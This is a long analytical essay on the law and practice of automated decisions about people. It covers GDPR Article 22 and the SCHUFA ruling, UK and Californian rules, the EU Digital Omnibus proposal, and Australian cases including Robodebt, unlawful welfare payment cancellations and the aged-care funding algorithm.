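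The other bank refuses 600 applicants and lends to 400. The judgment is less helpful here because the CJEU set no percentage, and its phrase "almost all" described the facts of that case. The CJEU also described the condition in two ways, once as a lender drawing "strongly" on the score and once as the score playing a "determining role". A score can weigh strongly without determining the result, so the applicant's lawyer would quote "strongly" and the agency's lawyer would quote "determining role".

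A refusal rate of 60% below the cut-off also means little without the rate above it. If the bank refuses 55% of applicants above the cut-off, the score hardly matters. If it refuses 3% of them, applicants with low scores are 20 times as likely to be refused, so it would be wrong to call the score's influence weak.

An average refusal rate can hide a group of applicants whose scores alone decide the outcome. Suppose the second bank has another, lower cut-off. It refuses all 500 applicants below that line without opening their files, and its officers read the other 500 files and refuse 100. The overall refusal rate is still 60%, but an applicant in the bottom group will be refused regardless of what she writes on the form. Since Article 22 protects the individual, it makes sense to compare her with people who had similarly low scores.

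Even a 98% refusal rate doesn't prove that the score drives the refusals. People with low scores often have low incomes and old debts too, and officers who never saw the score might refuse most of them anyway. A regulator could test this by having officers decide a sample of files with the score hidden. If they still refused 97%, the score would have little effect. If they refused 70%, the score would have contributed to about 280 of the 980 refusals. The CJEU didn't ask for such a test, but it would measure the score's influence better than a refusal rate does.

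### Should a bank lend on a score alone?

Credit is one of the better candidates for automation. A loan of a few hundred euros doesn't earn enough to cover an hour of a loan officer's time, so if the law required a person to decide, lenders would stop offering some small loans or charge more for them. An automated score also doesn't depend on which branch the applicant visits, and lenders find out whether their predictions were right by seeing whether borrowers repay.

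That last advantage is weaker than it looks, because a bank learns only about the people it lends to. The bank that refuses 980 of 1,000 low scorers sees how only 20 of them behave, and those 20 are probably unusual, so it could keep a cut-off that is far too strict for years without noticing. The bank that lends to 400 is much more likely to notice. A bank that wants to automate could lend small sums to a few randomly chosen people below the cut-off and treat the losses as the cost of checking the model.

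OQ said that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. An error at an agency that serves many lenders affects an applicant at each of them, whereas a prejudiced branch manager does harm in only one branch. SCHUFA also kept its weights secret, so OQ couldn't tell whether the disputed entries were the reason she was refused the loan.

Adding an officer at the bank would not have fixed this, because the officer would have seen the same score and known as little about its origin. Someone at the agency could have helped OQ by checking the disputed entries and recalculating the score, while someone at the bank could have considered circumstances that the score leaves out, such as a new job. The CJEU's ruling helps borrowers at the agency, where they previously had no right to human intervention.

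German law also protects borrowers without human review of each case, by restricting in advance what goes into a score. Under the section at issue in SCHUFA, a score may not rest exclusively on address data, and the data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. An unpaid debt counts only under certain conditions, for example if a court has confirmed it or the debtor has acknowledged it. Sending reminders is not enough to make a debt count if the person disputes it. Such rules can't help an applicant with unusual circumstances, but they prevent some bad refusals and cost much less than having a second person read every file.

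Automatic approval of small loans seems easy to defend. Automatic refusal is defensible too if the applicant can get the data corrected and a person with lending authority will then review the application again. Without those conditions, the speed of automatic refusal mostly benefits the lender.

### When human involvement is more than token

The best-known guidance on Article 22 comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. In guidelines revised in 2018 and later endorsed by the Board, the group wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing them. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should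 consider all the relevant data.

Osei might fail this test in several ways. He may lack authority if his manager must approve every departure from the software. He may lack competence if nobody has taught him what a 0.7 means. If his screen shows the 12 points but not the medical letters, he isn't considering the relevant data. The guidelines' short formula doesn't include time, but the other requirements imply it. An official who clears 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little to weigh a medical history.

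The Dutch courts applied the test in a case that drivers brought against Uber, which had closed their accounts after its systems flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist risk team investigated such signs and that two team members had to agree before a driver lost access. The Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 that this was a human decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

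On paper, Uber's procedure required specialists, an investigation and unanimity, but two people who both defer to the same alert add no more judgment than one. The appeal also depended on proof. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so it needs records of what its reviewers opened, what they asked the person and how often they reached a different result. No single figure is enough to establish whether reviewers exercise judgment, because a team that never overrides the software may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the software may be very good. A sample of files with a few planted errors would help to tell which.

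*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade site PPC Land, links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

Under the guidelines, careful human review takes a decision out of Article 22, but under SCHUFA, careful review at the bank doesn't exempt the agency's score if the refusals follow the score anyway. These positions are compatible as long as different organisations produce and use the score. Within a single organisation, it remains unsettled how much weight a court would give to review by a conscientious official who agrees with the software 98% of the time.

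### The British and Californian definitions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling. A British court can therefore take account of a score's influence, much as the CJEU did in SCHUFA. That judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it.

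The bigger change is that a UK bank generally needs no exception to refuse loans automatically if the decision uses only ordinary data, such as income and payment history, whereas an EU bank needs one of the three. The UK bank must still tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. The restrictions for health data and other sensitive categories remain close to the old ones, so someone in Keane's position in the UK would keep most of her protection, while someone in OQ's position would lose some. Ministers may also make regulations that declare whether a described kind of involvement is meaningful, so they could either rule out the two-minute review or approve it.

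California specifies in the most detail what the human reviewer must do. In 2025 the state's privacy agency issued regulations on automated decision-making technology, which they define as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about hiring, housing, health care and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

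These businesses must give people notice before use and let them opt out of the automated decision, although in many cases they can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The rules cover businesses, not government agencies, so they would not help Keane. They may also help borrowers less than their mention of lending suggests, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a consumer puts in a bank's loan application.

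California's definition would also treat the 98% bank differently from how the CJEU would. If the bank's officers understood the score, studied each file and had the power to lend, the loans would fall outside the regulations however often the officers followed the score. This definition is easier for a business to apply, because it can train its reviewers and check their work. But a business can satisfy every element and still have reviewers who trust the machine too much.

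| | EU, present Article 22 | UK, 2025 Act | California, 2025 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, but tighter limits for sensitive data | Permission with notice, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Human involvement that takes a decision outside the rules | Someone with authority and competence who considers the relevant data; a bought-in score may still count as a decision | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the result |
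| Software alone refuses an ordinary loan | Lawful only under an exception | Generally lawful with safeguards | Often outside the rules because of the exemption for financial data |
| Software alone refuses Keane's benefit | Needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar to the EU | Outside the rules, because the agency is not a business |

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

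In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposed text, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the same three situations as now. The text would also specify what "necessary" means in the contract exception. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, criticizes both changes in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026).

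EDRi objects that the Commission's text would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. This change in form matters less than it sounds, because the text allowed automated decisions "only where" one of the three conditions held, and any other automated decision would still have been unlawful. It would probably have some effect, though, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

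The objection about necessity is stronger. Under the Working Party's strict interpretation in its guidelines, automation isn't necessary if there is an effective and less intrusive way to reach the decision. It may be necessary, for example, when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't practically sift them by hand. A bank with enough loan officers would struggle to show the same need. Under the Commission's proposal, the bank could rely on the contract exception even if its officers could have decided the application. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but only after the decision and only if they asked for it. Lenders, insurers and online platforms would gain most. Keane's agency would gain nothing because her benefit rests on a statute, not a contract.

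Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, at first rejected the change. An early 2026 Council text deleted it and left Article 22 as it was, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft*. By April a softer version had returned. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency explained that its compromise kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. Recital 38 brought back the looser idea of necessity, which does not require that only software could take the decision. A later presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), shows that neither the article nor the recital had changed by 11 June.

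Supporters of reform were unhappy with this way of legislating. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council was shortening the articles and expanding the recitals, which gives more power to the regulators who interpret them. A recital does not bind as an article does, but it can still influence a court. In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on recital 71 both for the breadth of "decision" and for the safeguards that national laws must contain. A bank could cite recital 38 in the same way, with a good chance of success.

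The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Public debate has mostly concerned cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. The June wording is the clearest indication of the Council's position on Article 22, though governments had four more months to change it.

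The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Rudl reports that it should have one in February 2027, and negotiations between the two institutions can begin only then. Until an agreed text takes effect, the present Article 22 applies, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

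## Fully automated decisions under fixed rules

Under Article 22, a public body in the EU usually needs a law authorising it to let software decide claims like Keane's. Whoever turns a statute into a program makes many of the decisions in the process, but legislators authorise rule-based systems most readily because a fixed rule seems to leave nothing for an official to decide.

### From statute to code

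Suppose the statute gives Keane 4 points if she "is unable to walk 200 metres". An analyst writes business rules, a specification in ordinary language, and a programmer turns them into code. The analyst has to settle questions the legislature left open, such as whether a claimant counts as able to walk if she needs a stick or can manage the distance only once a day. The analyst must also decide whether her own statement is enough proof or a doctor's letter is required, and how old the letter may be. The program needs a value to use when the record is missing.

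That last question decides Keane's case. If the program treats a blank as "able to walk", she scores 12 and loses, but if it stops the calculation and requests the letter, she scores 16 and wins. The statute doesn't mention blanks, so either program could pass for a faithful translation. An official who wrongly assumed that a missing letter meant a healthy claimant would harm only the people whose files they handled, whereas the analyst's assumption applies to every claimant. If 2% of 50,000 claimants have no letter on file, 1,000 people get no points for difficulty walking, however severe it is.

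Working in two stages also makes some mistakes hard to find. Testers often compare the program with the business rules, which catches coding errors but misses places where the rules misstate the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an Australian investigation report, repeats the office's advice to start testing from the legislation and to test again whenever the system changes.

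How easily a rule can be automated also depends on the verb in the statute. "The agency must refuse" converts directly into an instruction such as "if the score is below 15, refuse", but "the agency may refuse" doesn't, because it leaves the outcome open even when the condition is met. An analyst can still write "always refuse", but that makes the discretionary decision in advance for thousands of people whose circumstances nobody has looked at.

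### The conditions in Germany, Sweden and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment where the law lets it make the final judgement on whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

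A lawyer can mostly apply this test by reading the statute. But it doesn't resolve the blank in Keane's file, where the analyst had to choose even though "unable to walk 200 metres" gives nobody discretion. Section 24 of the same act helps a little by requiring an authority that uses automation to take account of significant facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would have missed. German tax returns have a field for this purpose, and an entry there is a reason for an official to handle the return. This is a simple way to capture facts that have no field of their own, provided the taxpayer knows which facts to report.

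Section 35a doesn't govern tax or social benefits, which have their own procedural codes. Keane's German counterpart would come under the social code, which allows full automation where there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. This condition is looser than Section 35a's because someone must decide what counts as a reason, and may do so in the software.

Sweden's general rule is much shorter. Since July 2018 its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed one official, several officials together or an automated procedure to make a decision. The provision does not exclude discretionary decisions. Other law still applies, including the duty to give reasons and Article 22, but a Swedish agency has to decide for itself which decisions are unsuitable for automation.

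Finland set more detailed conditions in 2023. Under *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023), the official Swedish-language text of the amending act, an authority may let software close a case without anyone approving the result if nothing in the case calls for case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already judged the parts that do. Keane's claim could meet the second condition. A caseworker would assess how far she can walk, and software would add up the points and send the decision. The authority must base automated decisions on processing rules it has already drawn up from the law, so the analyst's work counts as part of deciding under the act.

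A person who receives such a decision must be able to ask for a free review of all of it, unless the software simply granted a request that concerns nobody else. Software may not decide the review. The authority must also disclose in the decision that it was automated and where to find the authority's formal decision to introduce the system. Hirvonen (2023) describes the Finnish legislation as limited to rule-based, fully automated decisions. The transport agency Traficom therefore uses no learning AI for these decisions and passes any case that needs further investigation to an official.

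An authority can also stay outside these rules by involving an official in the decision. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software drafts some decisions, but these don't count as automated because an officer then handles them. As under Article 22, this gives authorities an incentive to involve an official, with the risk that the official adds little to the decision.

Finnish Customs has one of the more sensible designs. It doesn't automate sanctions, and it has people process some cases that software could decide, chosen partly by risk and partly at random. The random cases allow an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If officials redo 1,000 of them and reach a different result in 8, the error rate is about 0.8%, which would mean about 4,000 mistakes in a year with 500,000 decisions. Cases chosen for risk would overstate the rate because they contain more errors than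 usual, and complaints would understate it because many people never notice a mistake. Officials should check the letters as well as the outcomes, given the defects in VA's automated letters.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme consistently applied a fixed rule that was unlawful. The government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates it from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

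The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held a figure for the year. When the yearly figure was higher than the income someone had declared, the department asked them to explain. If they didn't supply pay records, the system spread the year's earnings evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

For example, a man might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose his job, and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. Dividing his annual income of $26,000 by 26 assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. In this example, the benefit is simplified to $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200.

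| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received, correctly | None | $600 |
| Benefit allowed on the averaged figure | None claimed | $200 |
| False overpayment | None | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,200. Averaging also understates his earnings while he was working, but that doesn't help him, because he claimed nothing then. Another man might have earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while claiming for 13 of them. His annual income would also be $26,000, but he would really owe the $5,200. The annual figure is therefore a good reason to check for a debt, but establishing whether there is one requires the dates on the payslips.

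Income averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours, and that students' academic year doesn't match the tax year. The rule was therefore least reliable for people who move on and off benefits.

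Officials used averaging before Robodebt, but relatively rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the legal magazine LSJ. They could also investigate a mismatch and ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt removed that investigation and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that taking people out of the process was meant to let the department make a year's worth of interventions in a week.

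Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. Besides refunding money and cancelling debts, the government agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action in 2020 and a further A$475 million in 2025. These sums do not cover the distress the scheme caused or the deaths that the commission connected with it.

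The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations, two of them specifically about automated decisions. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which people have a clear path to review, departments' websites explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts can examine the business rules and algorithms. The second is that it consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

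According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission wanted systems designed "with human agency at [their] centre", but neither recommendation would have an official approve every result. Publishing the business rules might have done more good. A welfare lawyer who read "divide annual income by the number of fortnights" would have seen the problem within minutes. Another recommendation would require anyone proposing a new policy to state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, which puts the check at the proposal stage, when one person's objection could have stopped every false debt.

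### A changed law and an unchanged program

The Robodebt rule was unlawful from the beginning, whereas Australia's automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments complied with the statute until Parliament changed one word of it.

Job seekers on benefits have to complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, which was introduced in 2018. Under the framework, employment services companies record a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, and two assessments that the person is able to comply, the next failure can cost a week's payment and the one after that two weeks'. A third failure, usually the eighth in total according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, can end the payment. The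 person then has to apply again and gets nothing for four weeks.

An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, took part in that last decision by considering whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found no reasonable excuse, they recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. This was consistent with the law at the time, under which the department "must" reduce or cancel the payment once the official had rejected the excuse.

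In April 2022 the rule on cancelling payments changed from "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The explanatory material gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. But nobody changed the program, so recording a failure still cancelled the payment, and officials didn't consider whether that was appropriate. By July 2024 the system had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people.

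The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced how two agencies missed this. DEWR thought the amendment would bring the law closer to existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Almost a year before the law took effect, Services Australia did ask about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". Within days DEWR assured it that processes would stay the same, and the Ombudsman saw no sign of further objection.

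Quality checks didn't catch the problem because they rested on the same assumption. Services Australia looked for decisions the law didn't support, but believed the law supported automatic cancellation. DEWR tested whether the software matched its business rules, and the Ombudsman could not be satisfied that those tests checked compliance with the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, including four months after it received draft legal advice.

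Australian social security law lets the department's secretary use computer programs to make decisions, which count as the secretary's own. A condition like Germany's would have made the automatic step unlawful from the day that "may" came into force. Finland's would have done the same, because an official had judged the excuse but not the penalty. Such a condition gives the department's lawyers a definite question to ask each time a statute changes, though it doesn't repair a program. The Ombudsman considers it unsettled in Australia whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

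The losses fell heavily on people with little money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) found that 46% of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of the service's users. Some 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each, which is roughly four weeks of the basic payment. The Ombudsman thought the process unfair because anyone wanting more had to make another claim and produce evidence from up to three years earlier.

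A separate fault affected far more decisions. Job seekers whose payments are on hold have four weeks to get back in touch before cancellation. DEWR acknowledges in *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* that the IT system had been using the wrong dates for this period since a change in December 2020. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, counts more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in one year before DEWR paused them. In the same statement, the legal network Economic Justice Australia estimates that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. Both groups oppose the framework, and DEWR has accepted only that people affected since 2020 may be eligible for compensation.

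### Australia's repairs

The government responded by bringing back human decision-makers. In December 2025 it announced A$44 million, largely to fund them, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). They are to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before anyone loses money for missing a task, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The department will remove automation only "where required by law", so the statute's wording will again determine where a person has to act.

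DEWR corrected the dates and restarted the reconnection cancellations on 26 October 2026. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, its secretary, Simon Duggan, said he expected the penalties for persistent failures to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once the human safeguards were in place.

Resuming cancellations before finishing the Digital Protections Framework is hard to defend. In 2022 Parliament required the secretary to issue the framework, covering natural justice, privacy, freedom from bias and other safeguards. More than four years later it is still a draft, on which DEWR consulted the public in September 2026. The welfare organisation ACOSS objects that cancellations have returned without it. DEWR can reply that the date error was a specific fault, which it has fixed. But the consultancy Deloitte had found in an independent review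 in June 2025 that the whole system was increasingly unstable and that nobody could vouch for its decisions, so it would have been safer to finish the protections first.

### Would an approving official have caught it?

These failures have different causes. Robodebt's rule was wrong, the reconnection system applied a reasonable rule to the wrong dates, and the cancellations for persistent failures were made without a judgement that the law required a person to make. Whether an official's approval of each case would have helped depends largely on what the official could see and was allowed to do.

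| Fault | Official who sees only the system's result | Official who checks the records and speaks to the person | Test of the program against the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged income | Would approve, since the arithmetic is correct | Would find it from dated payslips | Would find it before the first debt |
| Wrong reconnection dates | Would approve | Would find it by recounting the four weeks | Would find it with a few test cases |
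| No decision on whether to cancel | Would approve, unless told of the new power | Could make the missing judgement, if told of the power | Would find the gap but could not fill it |
| Missing personal circumstances | Would approve | Would often find them | Would not find them |

Requiring an official to approve each debt would have done little about Robodebt. An official who saw $26,000 of income divided over 26 fortnights could have confirmed the arithmetic, and even one who had doubts would have been working under a policy that accepted averaging. The useful check was an investigator asking for payslips, but the scheme existed largely to avoid paying for that work. Human investigation would also have slowed the issuing of false debts, as it would have slowed the fraud accusations in Michigan.

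The agency could have afforded human checks for the date error. At 15 minutes each, checking 80,000 cancellations would have taken 20,000 hours, about a year's work for a dozen full-time staff, which is not much for a national benefits agency. But the officials would have had to work from the original notices, because an official who trusted the date on the screen would have repeated the error. A tester could have found the error in 2020 by checking 20 invented cases against a calendar.

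The case for a human decision is strongest when payments are cancelled for persistent failures, and compensation figures give a rough measure of what such a decision might have achieved. DEWR aimed to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if somebody had exercised the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the 964 people affected. In practice it paid where the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the records, and some of that information might not have changed the result. Even so, a large share of these people probably lost four weeks' income because nobody considered whether their payments should be cancelled.

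However, an official was already handling each of those cases. That official had the authority to reject an excuse but didn't know about the power to spare the job seeker anyway, and often had little information. In the Services Australia interviews that the Commonwealth Ombudsman observed, employment providers had supplied only minimal, generic background, and outcomes depended most on how well job seekers could speak up for themselves to a stranger. In one quarter of 2024, 61% of the findings that a job seeker was not capable of meeting the requirements were based on newly disclosed information. The decision-makers Australia is now hiring will need time for these interviews, because much of the information that should change the result isn't in the file.

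## When officials may not overrule the result: aged care assessment in Australia

Since 1 November 2025, algorithms have determined how much help at home an older Australian qualifies for and how soon it arrives. An assessor collects the facts in a long, publicly funded interview of a kind that job seekers seldom get, and an official called an assessment delegate issues the decision. Neither the assessor nor the delegate may replace the algorithms' result with their own.

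The program, Support at Home, pays for services such as housework, nursing and personal care. Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide from a care provider, lists annual budgets from A$10,731 in class 1 to A$78,106 in class 8. The class 5 budget is A$10,001 higher than the class 4 budget.

### From the interview to the funding class

Joan Whitby, a fictional 81-year-old widow, lives alone and has a rare nerve disease that is quickly weakening her hands and legs. An assessor visits her and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (2023) lists 13 sections, which cover matters such as medical conditions, physical function, memory, behaviour and home safety. If her answers warrant it, the assessor adds standard clinical tests, such as those for mobility or depression.

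One algorithm turns the answers into a funding class, and another puts Whitby in one of four priority categories: urgent, high, medium or standard. As money becomes available, it goes to people according to their category and approval date (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation*, 2025). Whitby needs both results to be right, because even with a generous budget, a standard priority could leave her waiting while her hands get worse.

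The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. In principle, anyone could therefore check it as easily as Keane's points table, but the public could not see enough of the rules to do so. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Until outside experts can reproduce results, someone helping Whitby can check her answers but not how the algorithm uses them to determine her class.

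Suppose the algorithm puts Whitby in class 3 but the assessor thinks she belongs in class 5, which pays A$17,731 a year more. The assessor's opinion makes no difference. According to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), this is because section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires the delegate who decides the class to follow "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules", which for Support at Home means using the algorithm. The delegate formally makes the decision but has no authority to reach a different result, so EU regulators would probably call it solely automated.

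The assessment manual still allows assessors to override the result in a few cases. They may recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a permanent place in residential care for someone who won't also receive ongoing home support. They may not move anyone from one ongoing class to another. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) also covers amending an assessment that has been returned to the assessor, so Whitby's assessor can correct a wrong answer.

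An assessor who can't change the class may be tempted to influence it by recording Whitby as a little less able than she is. The assessor would not have to justify this judgement, because it would be hidden in the answers, and an auditor would take it for fact.

### The government's case

Under the previous program, an assessor recommended the level of funding. The Department of Health and Aged Care offered assessors a guidance framework, but its *Guidance Framework for Home Care Package Level User Guide* (2024) states that the framework "does not replace clinical judgement". According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government chose to end that arrangement in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget.

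The department's main reason for barring overrides is consistency. Two people with the same needs should get the same budget, whichever assessor they meet and however well their families argue for them. The department also argues that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method divides it fairly. This argument is stronger here than it would be for Keane's benefit, because Support at Home has a queue. If an assessor adds money to one person's budget out of sympathy, someone the assessor has never met may wait longer for help. Raising one person from class 4 to class 5 costs nearly as much as a class 1 budget.

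The department also disputes that it has made assessors redundant. In its talking points for assessment organisations, it says that assessors use clinical judgement when they complete the tool and then work with the older person on a support plan. It promises to monitor the algorithm's results and advise the government on refinements.

The department argues that the method is sound, citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

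The department's own papers support the Ombudsman's caution. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed data from the 2023 trial, which had produced 22,002 assessments in three months, to see whether it was fit for building a classification system that would at first run alongside human funding decisions. The review did not cover whether such a system could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The firm thought it prudent to run such systems for a period without letting them determine funding. It also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the depression scale and each of two incontinence scales with fewer than 3% of participants, probably because few others met the criteria, and had seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial.

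The 2024–25 assessments could be better evidence, because the ban on overriding the class and priority took effect only in November 2025. The records should show how often assessors disagreed with the tool before then, and whether they usually wanted more funding or less. The count of 200,000 completed forms doesn't measure either. Aged Care Guide reports evidence at a Senate hearing that the department had not trialled the algorithm before the rollout. That is compatible with 22,000 trials of the questions, because testing the questions doesn't test the budgets the algorithm derives from the answers. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials also said they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

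Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that errors compound across the IAT's 11 validated clinical tests, each of which has its own error rate. The size of the combined error depends on whether the individual errors are independent. If an algorithm simply added 11 scores that were each typically off by one point, independent errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by √11, or about 3.3 points. If one assessor overrated Whitby's abilities by one point on every test, the total would be off by 11. Even a one-point error could put somebody on the border between two classes in the wrong one.

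The article's other, more serious objection is that no study has established how well these assessments predict the services people later need. Without such a study, nobody can tell whether the algorithm makes scattered mistakes or generally sets budgets too low. An override can help with scattered mistakes, but if budgets are generally too low, the department should change the algorithm, because an override would help only the people whose assessors objected.

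### Complaints, reviews and the missing error rate

Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that, by the time of the vote in July 2026, the Older Persons Advocacy Network spoke of hundreds of complaints and the industry body Ageing Australia said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Ageing Australia represents providers, who earn more when their clients have larger budgets, but that doesn't make its examples wrong. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr said the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support had made him doubt the tool. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits and the structure of co-payments among the features of the program that too often speed up older people's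 decline.

Figures that Aged Care Guide published in mid-2026 cover 541 formal review requests with a recorded outcome. Reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

| Share of decisions that reviewers changed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Among reviews that ended in a ruling | 132 of 224 | 59% |
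| Among all requests with a recorded outcome | 132 of 541 | 24% |
| Among assessments, if there were 200,000 | 132 of 200,000 | 0.07% |

None of these figures is an error rate. The 59% comes from people who objected and persisted, who probably had better grounds than most. Using the 0.07% as an error rate would mean counting everyone who accepted the result as correctly assessed, including people too ill or tired to object. That figure also relies on a rough number of assessments from the year before the change. Even a rise in requests after November 2025 would be hard to interpret, because the program was new and newspapers were writing about it.

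The rulings are also ambiguous. If a reviewer has to apply the same algorithm as the delegate, affirming class 3 shows only that the algorithm produces class 3 from the assessor's recorded answers. A changed decision may mean that the assessor recorded something wrongly or that the person's health got worse.

To estimate the error rate, the department could draw 1,000 finished assessments at random and have experienced clinicians set a class for each person without seeing the algorithm's result. Two clinicians should judge each case independently, because the extent of their disagreement would show how much precision anyone can expect. The department could also let assessors record the class they would have chosen and a one-sentence reason, even while their opinion has no effect on the result. This would take a minute or two per assessment and would show where assessors' choices differ from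 the algorithm's results.

### The Ombudsman's findings

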